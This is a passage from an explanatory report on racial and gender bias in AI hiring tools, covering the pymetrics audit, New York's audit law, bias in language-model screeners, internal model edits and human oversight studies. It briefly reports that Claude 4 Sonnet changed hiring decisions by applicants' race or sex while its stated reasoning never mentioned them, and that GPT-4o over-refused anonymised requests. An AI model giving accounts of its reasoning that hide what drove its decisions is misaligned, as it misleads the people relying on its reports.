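| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the models had treated the group like the most-recommended one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

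The last row, which for Black applicants amounts to about 7.5% of all their applications, is a better measure of the harm than the 25.87% figure. The models recommended many of the people who applied to these positions, so 25.87% is not the share of Black applicants' applications that they wrongly rejected.

An invented example shows how pooling can hide such a gap. One vendor screens applicants for a finance job and a warehouse job.

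| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 480 of 800 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Warehouse | 140 of 200 (70%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 640 of 1,000 (64%) | 1.00 |

The software recommends Black applicants at a lower rate than other applicants for the finance job and at no higher rate for the warehouse job. Yet when the two jobs are pooled, Black applicants have the highest recommendation rate, because most of them applied for the job where the software recommends a larger share of applicants.

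Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out when positions are averaged. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gives the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, and says this is roughly what they found. The research paper's tables contain few reversals that strong, with adverse impact against white applicants in only 4 of 877 positions. Much of the masking probably came from averaging positions that had large gaps with many more that had small ones.

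The researchers could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so it is unclear why models that had passed before release failed in use. Applicants for a given job may have played differently from the test group, much as Amsterdam's real applicants differed from its training cases. Even small differences could make a model fail if it had only just passed. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths” Rule*, warn that building a model to meet this kind of test creates new problems, including the possibility of gaming the test. pymetrics could also customise its fairness testing for a client. The company may have later caught and replaced some of the failing models.

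Only 40% of applicants reported their race, and the researchers had to leave out positions with too few who did. They expect this led them to undercount adverse impact. On the other hand, they applied an American rule to applicants from around the world. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave none, so many of the failing positions may not come under US law.

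### The same people turned away

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many employers relying on the same or similar algorithms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models each employer's choice between ranking candidates by its own, less accurate judgement and using a more accurate ranking that its competitors also use. The danger for applicants is that anyone placed low on a shared ranking is placed low at every employer that uses it.

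pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and used them again for new applications. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer, so an applicant whom such a model rejected at one company would get the same score at another. Few people applied to two employers with the same model, but different models could also give similar weight to the same results.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore looked for systemic rejection, where the software rejects a person for every position she applies to. Some people will have this experience by bad luck alone. If the decisions were independent, and s is the share of applicants that each position recommends, then for k positions:

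expected share rejected everywhere = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

If four positions each recommended 58.2% of applicants, the average rate, and their decisions were independent, about 3% of applicants would be rejected from all four. Among people who actually made four applications, the models rejected 10% from all four. The researchers calculated the expected rates using each position's actual recommendation rate, and systemic rejection was more common than expected for every number of applications. Of the 522 people who made exactly ten applications, 4% were rejected from all ten, which is only about 20 people. Most applicants (84%) applied only once.

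Separate employers might also reject the same people because they all recognise a weak candidate. To check this, the researchers used the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 large companies. They treated résumés with the same name and other main characteristics as one applicant, and found that rejections closely matched what would be expected if the companies decided independently.

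This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally attractive, so there were few weak candidates for employers to agree on rejecting. Real applicants differ in ability, which Bommasani and colleagues could not measure. Their results show that pymetrics' models tended to reject the same people, but not how much of this was because the employers shared a vendor.

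A simulation gives some evidence that these people were suited to at least some jobs. pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and even the least successful of the 939 applicants with usable results was recommended by 52 models. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a wider but still realistic job search. In that simulation, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

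### No managers to compare with

Nobody asked hiring managers to judge the same applicants, so the study can't show whether pymetrics was more or less biased than the people it partly replaced. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* says such tools "increase racial bias", which goes beyond the evidence. Companies in Kline and colleagues' experiment contacted Black applicants 0.92 times as often as white ones, close to pymetrics' pooled ratio of 0.90, but this comparison can't settle the question because the experiment's applicants had equivalent qualifications. Some of the gap at pymetrics may reflect real differences in how well applicants suited the jobs, or differences in game play unrelated to the work.

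The study is much stronger evidence about detecting bias. The researchers could count the decisions for each position, follow one person from employer to employer, and find out how hundreds of models would have judged someone who never applied, which they could not have done with managers. This supports Mullainathan's claim that bias is easier to find in software, but only for someone who has access and looks at the right figures. pymetrics gave the researchers its data voluntarily, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

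Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond when Lichtenberg (2026) asked for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, and the radio programme Marketplace could not reach pymetrics. There is no public account of what the company did about the failing positions, so the study is not evidence that the bias was easy to repair.

### What New York's audit law requires

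New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the software for disparate impact by race and sex within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit. Pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* presents one such audit, from July 2025. Harver tested its own software on 2024 data, and the auditor, BABL AI, checked the testing and gave it a pass in every category.

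By then, Black applicants had the highest pooled selection rate, at 59.0%, compared with 57.1% for white applicants. The models may have improved since 2022, but the published table combines all positions, so it could hide gaps like the one in the finance example. Race was unknown for 317,513 of about 475,000 applicants.

An employer might also read too much into a pass. Under BABL AI's criteria, a ratio below 0.8 requires a justification but does not automatically fail the audit. The auditor wrote that it "did not certify that the model is 'bias-free'", but the company wrote in its introduction to the same document that the results indicate its assessments are fair.

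Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to test each position separately. They note that the city's guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers, and that its worked example appears to merge positions as well. They also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers can decide whether it covers them.

### Correcting a score without using race

Since 1991, US law has barred employers from adjusting test scores or setting different cut-offs by race, so an employer that finds adverse impact in one job cannot legally close the gap by lowering the cut-off for Black applicants. pymetrics' method avoids the prohibition because it uses race only to choose among models before anyone applies. The same model and cut-off then apply to all applicants for a job.

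Correcting for bias after candidates have taken a test can also be illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. An employer that does this needs strong evidence that using the results would have broken the law. Wilson and colleagues add that choosing a less accurate model to meet a fairness standard that regulators do not recognise could lead to a legal dispute. That risk was one reason they and pymetrics left combinations of race and sex out of the audit.

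Employers now have less protection when they try to correct a gap. In 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, withdrew guidelines that had allowed some race-conscious measures where an employer's own analysis found adverse impact. Employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith, according to *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Venable.

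### Federal enforcement in 2026

Adverse impact is not illegal in itself. An employer can defend its procedure by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, but may still lose if a less discriminatory procedure would serve the same need. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on either question, so they can't say whether any of the 156 employers broke the law.

The federal government is unlikely to pursue the matter. A 2025 executive order directed the EEOC to remove disparate-impact claims from its enforcement, as Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains. The Justice Department has since argued that selection procedures are "presumptively job-related", which would make such claims much harder to win. Former EEOC leaders dispute this reading, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell.

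The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. National Law Review reported that the agency expected to do this in November 2026, effective January 2027, but it is unclear whether it kept to that schedule. Other agencies could still use the guidelines. Seyfarth reports that the EEOC has also voted to propose that employers no longer report the make-up of their workforces. Investigators use such data to look for disparate impact.

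None of this repeals the underlying statute, and people who believe software has discriminated against them can still sue. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued Workday, a large vendor, in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says companies using its software turned him down for more than 100 positions. According to Dunham, the judge has ruled that federal law can treat Workday as an employer because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do. In June 2026 the judge was still considering whether the company could also be liable under California law.

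## Language models that assess job applicants

pymetrics built its models for particular jobs and could choose a version with smaller gaps between groups before releasing it. Employers increasingly use general language models instead, the kind of software behind chatbots. A supplier first trains such a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. It then trains the model further on selected examples so that it follows instructions, a stage that developers call post-training. After that, an employer only has to write a prompt, which might ask the model to act as a recruiter, read a résumé and answer yes or no.

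This makes the software easy to adopt but harder to correct than a score built for one purpose. Optum could repair its care score by replacing cost with a better label. Nobody trained a general language model to predict who will do a particular job well, so it has no such label to replace. Its answers also change with the wording of the prompt, and the supplier may replace the model with a new version.

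### Bias from post-training

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, gave 29 models invented applicants for 177 occupations and stated each applicant's sex, race and any disability. The table shows how often the 20 post-trained models, and human employers in earlier résumé experiments, chose applicants from one group relative to otherwise identical applicants from the other.

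| | Language models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 13% more often | 4% more often |
| Black applicants, compared with white applicants | 9% more often | 32% less often |
| Disabled applicants, compared with non-disabled applicants | 6% less often | 41% less often |

The comparison is rough because the researchers told the models each applicant's race, whereas employers in résumé experiments usually see only a name. But it suggests that language models do not simply copy human bias.

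The researchers also compared ten models with their versions from before post-training. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black applicants about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled applicants. A supplier can't solve this by skipping post-training, because applicants' qualifications barely affected the earlier versions' assessments.

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model in their sample whose data are fully public. Safety examples that supported a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. This might explain the penalty, but the evidence comes from one family of models. Researchers could test the explanation by adding the missing examples, retraining the model and checking whether the penalty shrinks.

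In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models to choose between pairs of applicants and found a similar conflict between quality and bias. Post-training made the models 3.6% less likely to pick older applicants. In Olmo 3, the training step that added this bias also most improved the model's ability to pick well-matched applicants.

Post-training also made the ten models' decisions more similar. The share of applicants whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. Systemic rejection can therefore occur even when employers use different suppliers, though some of the similarity is probably due to the models being better at identifying suitable applicants.

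### A new version, a different bias

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in whether their names were distinctively Black or white. The results for three OpenAI models show that an update can substantially change how a model judges these pairs.

| Model | Release | Gap in callback rates |
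|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No clear gap |

The first gap is about as large as the one Kline and colleagues found among big American companies. If an employer had switched from each model to the next, its bias would have changed direction and then disappeared, even though the employer had corrected nothing. Updates could also bring a bias back, and a yearly audit like the one New York City requires may cover a model the employer no longer uses.

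None of the 13 models released since 2024 clearly favoured white names, and nine of them clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. The study included only one model from 2023, so it can't show that older models in general favoured white applicants. Its prompts were also short and gave few details about the employer beyond its name and location, and such details turn out to matter.

### Telling a model not to discriminate

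The cheapest repair is to add an instruction to the prompt. Earlier studies had found that this worked, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suspected that those tests were too simple. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and gave each one names that suggested a Black or white, male or female applicant. They tried four instructions, ranging from a brief reminder about discrimination law to a detailed account of fair hiring. The models included three commercial ones, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four that anyone can download: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3. (Marks works for Anthropic, which makes Claude.)

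With a bare prompt, the instructions against bias kept racial gaps in the downloadable models below 2 percentage points. The researchers then kept those instructions but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in Mistral's interview rates grew from 2 points to 11, and the three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

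The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted all phrases like "from all backgrounds" from Meta's description, which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test its prompt, find no bias, and then reintroduce it by adding a sentence about high standards.

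The models' explanations did not help to find the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name suggested a different race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. In this respect, asking a model for its reasons is no better than asking a hiring manager. The researchers found the bias by changing the names and comparing the answers, the kind of audit that Mullainathan says software makes easy.

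Later work supports the doubts about instructions. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, score 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. Women's names raised scores by an average of 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. An instruction to ignore names and gender made no meaningful difference overall. It reduced GPT-4o's preference for women by about a quarter, but Llama 3.3's preference, which had been too small to distinguish from chance, became clear.

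Removing the names worked much better and eliminated nearly all of the difference. But GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests, apparently because the marker that replaced each name triggered its safety filter. An employer that removed names without checking for refusals could lose applicants for a reason unrelated to their merits.

Details other than names can also suggest an applicant's ethnic background. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured applicants whose résumés mentioned a historically Black university over those who mentioned a mostly white one. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, removed names and kept the language section of every résumé identical, but varied the text about hobbies and community work. Nine models identified the applicant's ethnic background about 76% of the time. With the faintest clues, success ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model.

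A model can recognise someone's background without treating them differently, and Chen and Xiao show how easily a test can suggest otherwise. When they forced models to choose between two résumés, the impact ratio compared with Anglo applicants was 0.39, less than half what the four-fifths rule requires. When they allowed ties, the gap vanished, and seven of the nine models answered "tie" for at least 94% of pairs. Under the forced choice, the models had mostly picked whichever résumé came first.

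This calls for some caution about Bone and colleagues' results, which also come from forced choices, although they put each applicant first in half of the trials. It matters less for Karvonen and Marks, whose models judged one applicant at a time. But an employer with one vacancy can't accept a tie, so it still needs a fair way to break one.

### Editing the model from inside

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information about race and sex that a model uses while it reads a résumé. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers first ran the model on artificial scenarios in which only a person's race or sex changed. In each layer, they subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other. After rescaling, this difference gave them a direction, u, along which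 the two groups differ. They then found the midpoint, b, between the groups' average positions along that direction, and changed the activations v as follows:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u is the position of the activations along the direction. Suppose the average position is 4 for white names and 10 for Black names, so the midpoint is 7. If one applicant's résumé is at 5 and another's at 9, the edit moves both to 7 and leaves the rest of their activations unchanged. The researchers made this edit for race and sex in every layer and at every piece of text.

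The researchers tested the edit on the four downloadable models. Gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5, even with the company details and the demand for top candidates. Although they had derived the directions from artificial scenarios, the edit worked on real résumés. It also reduced the bias linked to universities, which deleting names would have missed.

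The edit also lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma-3 models. In prompts that had shown no bias, it changed the share of applicants accepted by at most 1.8 points. These results do not show whether an edited model still picks the best applicants, because no employer used the models and nobody tracked how the applicants did on the job. The study also did not test for bias by age or disability, which other researchers found that post-training made worse.

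This repair requires access to the model's internal numbers. Employers that rent a commercial model over the internet don't have that access, so they depend on the supplier to make the repair. They can still change the prompt, which is unreliable, or remove names, which is only a partial fix.

It is also unclear how well such edits work. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan that cut racial bias by about half but worked poorly when the prompt's format changed. Newer tests on tasks other than hiring have had mixed results. *GGSS* (2026) reports that an internal edit reduced bias in every image question-answering model it tested, while fairness instructions sometimes increased it. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) tested models that recommend books, films and games. Their edit made the internal differences between groups up to eight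 times smaller, but the groups' recommendations differed more in every condition they tried. A developer therefore has to check the model's decisions after an edit as well as its activations.

A model can also treat two groups equally in its decisions while distinguishing between them internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied mortgage decisions by a Gemma-3 model that treated applicants with Black and white names equally. Inside the model, the difference between the two groups grew from layer to layer. By amplifying this difference and adding it back at a sensitive layer, the researchers could reverse almost all of the model's decisions. They could also make the model consistently biased by adjusting fewer than 6,000 of its billions of numbers. Later changes to a model could therefore revive a bias that its supplier had suppressed, even if the original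 decisions were fair. The researchers could not trace the difference to specific features of the model, which makes a more precise repair difficult.

### An AI conducts the interview

A language model can also question applicants and leave the judgement to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that was hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and let the rest choose between the two.

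The AI and the recruiters followed the same interview guide, and both could ask follow-up questions. At the start, the AI told applicants that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
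|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do only as well as people, or worse. The extra offers do not seem to have gone to weaker candidates, since people who accepted an offer after an AI interview were slightly more likely to start the job and to stay for a month. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

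One explanation is that the AI followed the guide more consistently. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 topics, compared with a quarter of the human interviews, and recruiters ended far more interviews early. But the two groups also differed in who evaluated the applicant. A recruiter who conducted an interview also evaluated it, whereas after an AI interview the recruiter judged someone they had never spoken to. Part of the benefit may come from separating interviewing from evaluation, which a firm could do without AI.

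In a survey, 3.30% of applicants interviewed by the AI said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a person. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian takes this as a sign that the AI avoided some of the biases found in other studies.

The evidence for that is weak. The percentages represent 62 people in the AI group and 22 in the human group, and only 14% of the applicants invited to the survey completed it. The researchers compared about a dozen answers between the groups. If the answers were independent, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of finding at least one difference this clear by luck. Applicants may also fail to notice discrimination, particularly from a voice that is polite to everyone. A better test would compare how the AI changed men's and women's chances of an offer, but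 the main results do not report men and women separately.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how easily either kind of interviewer can be corrected, because nobody measured a bias in the AI or the recruiters and then tried to remove it. The firm changed its procedure, much as an employer does when it introduces structured interviews. The results are also of limited use for judging software that recommends whom to hire, because this AI did not, and people may follow a biased model's recommendations up to 90% of the time, according to an experiment cited in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

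All the jobs were entry-level and in one country. About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to a machine, and another 7% had technical failures. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm.

Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI. On average, they scored lower on tests than those who chose a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a follow-up study with the same firm. The study found that offering this choice helped the firm and highly skilled applicants but left less experienced applicants worse off than if the firm had assigned the interviewers.

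## Whether human reviewers correct biased recommendations

In one survey, 80% of organisations that screen applicants with AI said they did not reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Many employers and lawmakers hope that reviewers will notice biased recommendations and overrule them. Two large experiments suggest that reviewers often fail to do this, although records from a Danish recruitment agency suggest that they sometimes correct the bias.

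### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act turns this hope into a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess job applicants and borrowers. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that develops such a system, called the provider, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable these overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output in any particular case. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

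Neither duty applies to hiring software yet. National Law Review reports that the rules for such systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for hiring, credit, law enforcement and other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

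Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private company that installed a hiring tool in 2026 could therefore keep using it for years without meeting Article 14.

Awareness of automation bias may also do little to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A caseworker with two minutes for each file may know about automation bias and still accept most recommendations because she has no time to check them.

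### Green's objection and a reply

Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they assumed people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, he argues, such policies create "a false sense of security". An agency that can point to a human reviewer can more easily adopt a faulty algorithm, and the agency and its vendor can then avoid responsibility for the harm. Optum defended its care score in much this way. Green would rely mainly on oversight by institutions instead of individual reviewers.

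One reply is that the AI Act does not rely on reviewers alone. Article 14 is meant for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, and Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor how their systems work. Another is that people sometimes improve on a score. Allegheny County's social workers produced a much smaller racial gap than their score alone would have. But most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made worse predictions when they overruled their algorithm's score.

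Green's claim is therefore too general if it means that people can never oversee an algorithm. But he is right that an agency should find out whether its own reviewers can before relying on them.

### The European Commission's experiment

The Commission's research service tested human oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants, who added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to repay. The human resources professionals then tried to hire applicants who had done many sums, and the bankers tried to lend to those who had repaid generously. The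 professionals' pay depended on how well they chose.

The researchers trained two kinds of model to grade the applicants. The discriminatory kind used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The fair kind did not use gender or nationality. Each professional chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a discriminatory one. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of model had produced them, and warned those with the discriminatory kind that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

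The professionals followed both kinds of recommendation equally often. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper describes this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, though the grades did affect whom they chose.

| | No model | Fair model | Discriminatory model |
|---|---|---|---|
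| Gender | Favoured women | No clear preference | Favoured men |
| Nationality | Favoured Germans | Favoured Germans | Favoured Germans |

The gender bias that the fair model removed was therefore against men. The discriminatory model reversed it into a bias against women, which shows that even weak influence over reviewers can change which group is disadvantaged.

The fair model did not remove the professionals' bias by nationality. Before making any choices, the professionals said which kinds of applicant they preferred, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer their own nationality. The paper concludes that they overrode the fair model partly to suit these preferences, but the preferences predicted their choices about as well when they had a discriminatory model or no model.

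The professionals had little basis for judging when to override the discriminatory model, because they saw no facts about the applicants that it lacked. Most would have earned more by always following either kind of model. That advantage may be exaggerated, since the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with them. These professionals put their company's interests first when those conflicted with fairness, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They thought they were better than software at judging "soft" qualities and a candidate's particular circumstances. But they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well, and they wanted more guidance on when to override. Article 14 gives overseers the power to override but doesn't specify when they should use it.

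Thirteen volunteers may not be typical, but their answers suggest that a reviewer may recognise that a recommendation is unfair and still accept it because she thinks her employer would want her to. Training in automation bias would not solve this problem. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and clear rules for overriding recommendations.

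### Choosing between equal candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues made the candidates as similar as possible apart from race. (Kyra Wilson, who led this study, is not the Wilson who led the pymetrics audit.) Their 528 participants completed 1,526 hiring exercises for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each exercise, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview.

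Two of the five candidates were white men and two were men from one other group, either Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, and their names and membership of student and cultural groups indicated their race. The fifth was unqualified and was there to disguise the purpose of the study.

The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. A neutral AI recommended one white candidate and one of the others. A severely biased AI recommended both white candidates for high-status jobs and both of the others for low-status jobs, or the reverse. A moderately biased AI copied the preferences the researchers had measured in real language models, or reversed them.

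Participants chose white and other candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the AI was biased, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time, whether or not its bias matched common stereotypes. People with hiring experience were no less susceptible, and those who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant still followed the bias in some circumstances. Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington that, unless bias was obvious, people were "perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases".

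A participant who rejects the unqualified candidate has to choose three of the other four, so one group gets two interviews and the other gets one. If the favoured group gets two interviews in 90% of exercises, each of its members has a 95% chance of an interview, and each member of the other group has a 55% chance. Without bias, all four would have a 75% chance. The impact ratio of 0.58 (55% divided by 95%) would fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but it comes from a task that forced participants to turn down a qualified candidate.

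One intervention, an implicit association test taken before the exercise, made participants 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes. Forscher and colleagues found little sign that changing people's associations changes their behaviour, so the test may have worked by reminding participants about bias just before they decided, much as the video for hiring managers did. Nobody knows whether such a reminder would still work after a recruiter had seen it many times.

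Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules calling for a human in the loop are not enough. Its experiment is strong evidence that a reviewer who wasn't previously biased can pass on an AI's bias. It is weaker evidence about recruiters who have more time and can look for other candidates.

### Recruiters at Jobindex

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, its software has shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates at the start of each search. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined 58,765 of these jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. (Kaya works for Jobindex.)

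Recruiters can skip the list and search the database straight away, which they did for 21,695 jobs. For the other 37,070, they looked at the list, picked any candidates they wanted, and then searched for more. On average, recruiters looked at short summaries of about 106 candidates per job, opened 24 CVs and contacted 23 people.

The search results do not show a candidate's name, photograph, date of birth or gender. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021, so the researchers inferred any missing genders from first names. They divided women's selection rate by men's. This selection ratio works like the impact ratio used for pymetrics, except that men are always the comparison group. The rates cover everyone with an active CV, whatever the job. To compare the software with the recruiters, the researchers took as many candidates from the top of its list as the recruiter had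 contacted.

| | Women-to-men selection ratio |
|---|---|
| The software's top candidates, all jobs | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.854 |
| – from the list itself | 0.791 |
| – from their own search afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters and software together therefore came closest to equal treatment. Their advantage over recruiters alone is 0.041. The article's text gives it as 0.063, but for recruiters and software together, that figure counts only the candidates whom recruiters found in their later searches.

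Jobindex did not assign jobs at random, so the list may not have caused even the smaller difference. Recruiters chose whether to look at the list, often based on how hard the job seemed and which industry it was in. This seems to have affected the results. The software's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters looked at the list, which implies roughly 0.68 in the jobs where they skipped it. The software was the same in both cases, so the jobs themselves must have differed. That gap of about 0.03 is almost as large as the advantage that Kaya and Bogers attribute to combining people and software.

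The evidence that recruiters improved on the software is stronger, because it compares the two on the same jobs. Where recruiters looked at the list, the ratio was 0.710 among the software's top candidates and 0.791 among the people recruiters contacted from the list. The recruiters' choices were therefore more than a quarter closer to equal treatment, which is a ratio of 1.

The later searches produced an even higher ratio, and the article suggests that seeing the list first had a good influence on them. The ratio could also have risen because the list contained a large share of the suitable men, leaving relatively more women among the remaining candidates.

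The overall ratio also hides large differences between occupations, just as pymetrics' pooled figures hid differences between positions. In telecommunications, women were 37% as likely as men to be contacted, but among medical secretaries they were more than twice as likely. Since men and women often train for different work, a ratio of 1 would not necessarily be fair in every occupation.

Jobindex does not know who was eventually hired, but candidates' responses show that those on more balanced lists were no less likely to be interested in the job.

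### Warning reviewers about bias

If reviewers pass on bias because they don't notice it, showing it to them might help. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 Americans who had no special expertise. The participants read profiles based on real criminal records, with photographs added, and decided whether to grant parole. They decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart that indicated how biased the AI was and against which racial group.

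The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts, and balanced them so that neither gave useful information about a case. They measured each participant's racial gap as the difference, in either direction, between the shares of Black and white candidates the participant refused parole. The average gap was 27.1 percentage points without AI, 18.8 with recommendations alone, and 14.4 with both recommendations and charts.

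But participants made only 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts. Someone who decided 8 cases by tossing a coin would rarely refuse equal numbers of Black and white candidates, and would show a smaller gap over 32 cases. The last column of the table gives the average gap that coin-tossing would produce.

| | Decisions per person | Reported racial gap | Gap from tossing a coin |
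|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| With AI recommendations | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| With recommendations and bias charts | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

The figures are so close that the number of decisions could explain the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues say they ruled out this problem with a simulation before the experiment, but they would need to repeat the experiment with equal numbers of decisions to show that the charts worked.

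The charts did not clearly make participants less reliant on the AI either. Participants agreed with its recommendations 59% of the time without the charts and 57% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and they found the version with charts harder to use. In the Commission's experiment, a plain warning that a model might lead people to discriminate was no more effective. These results give an employer little reason to rely on a warning, though they don't show that warnings can never work.

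### Why the results differ

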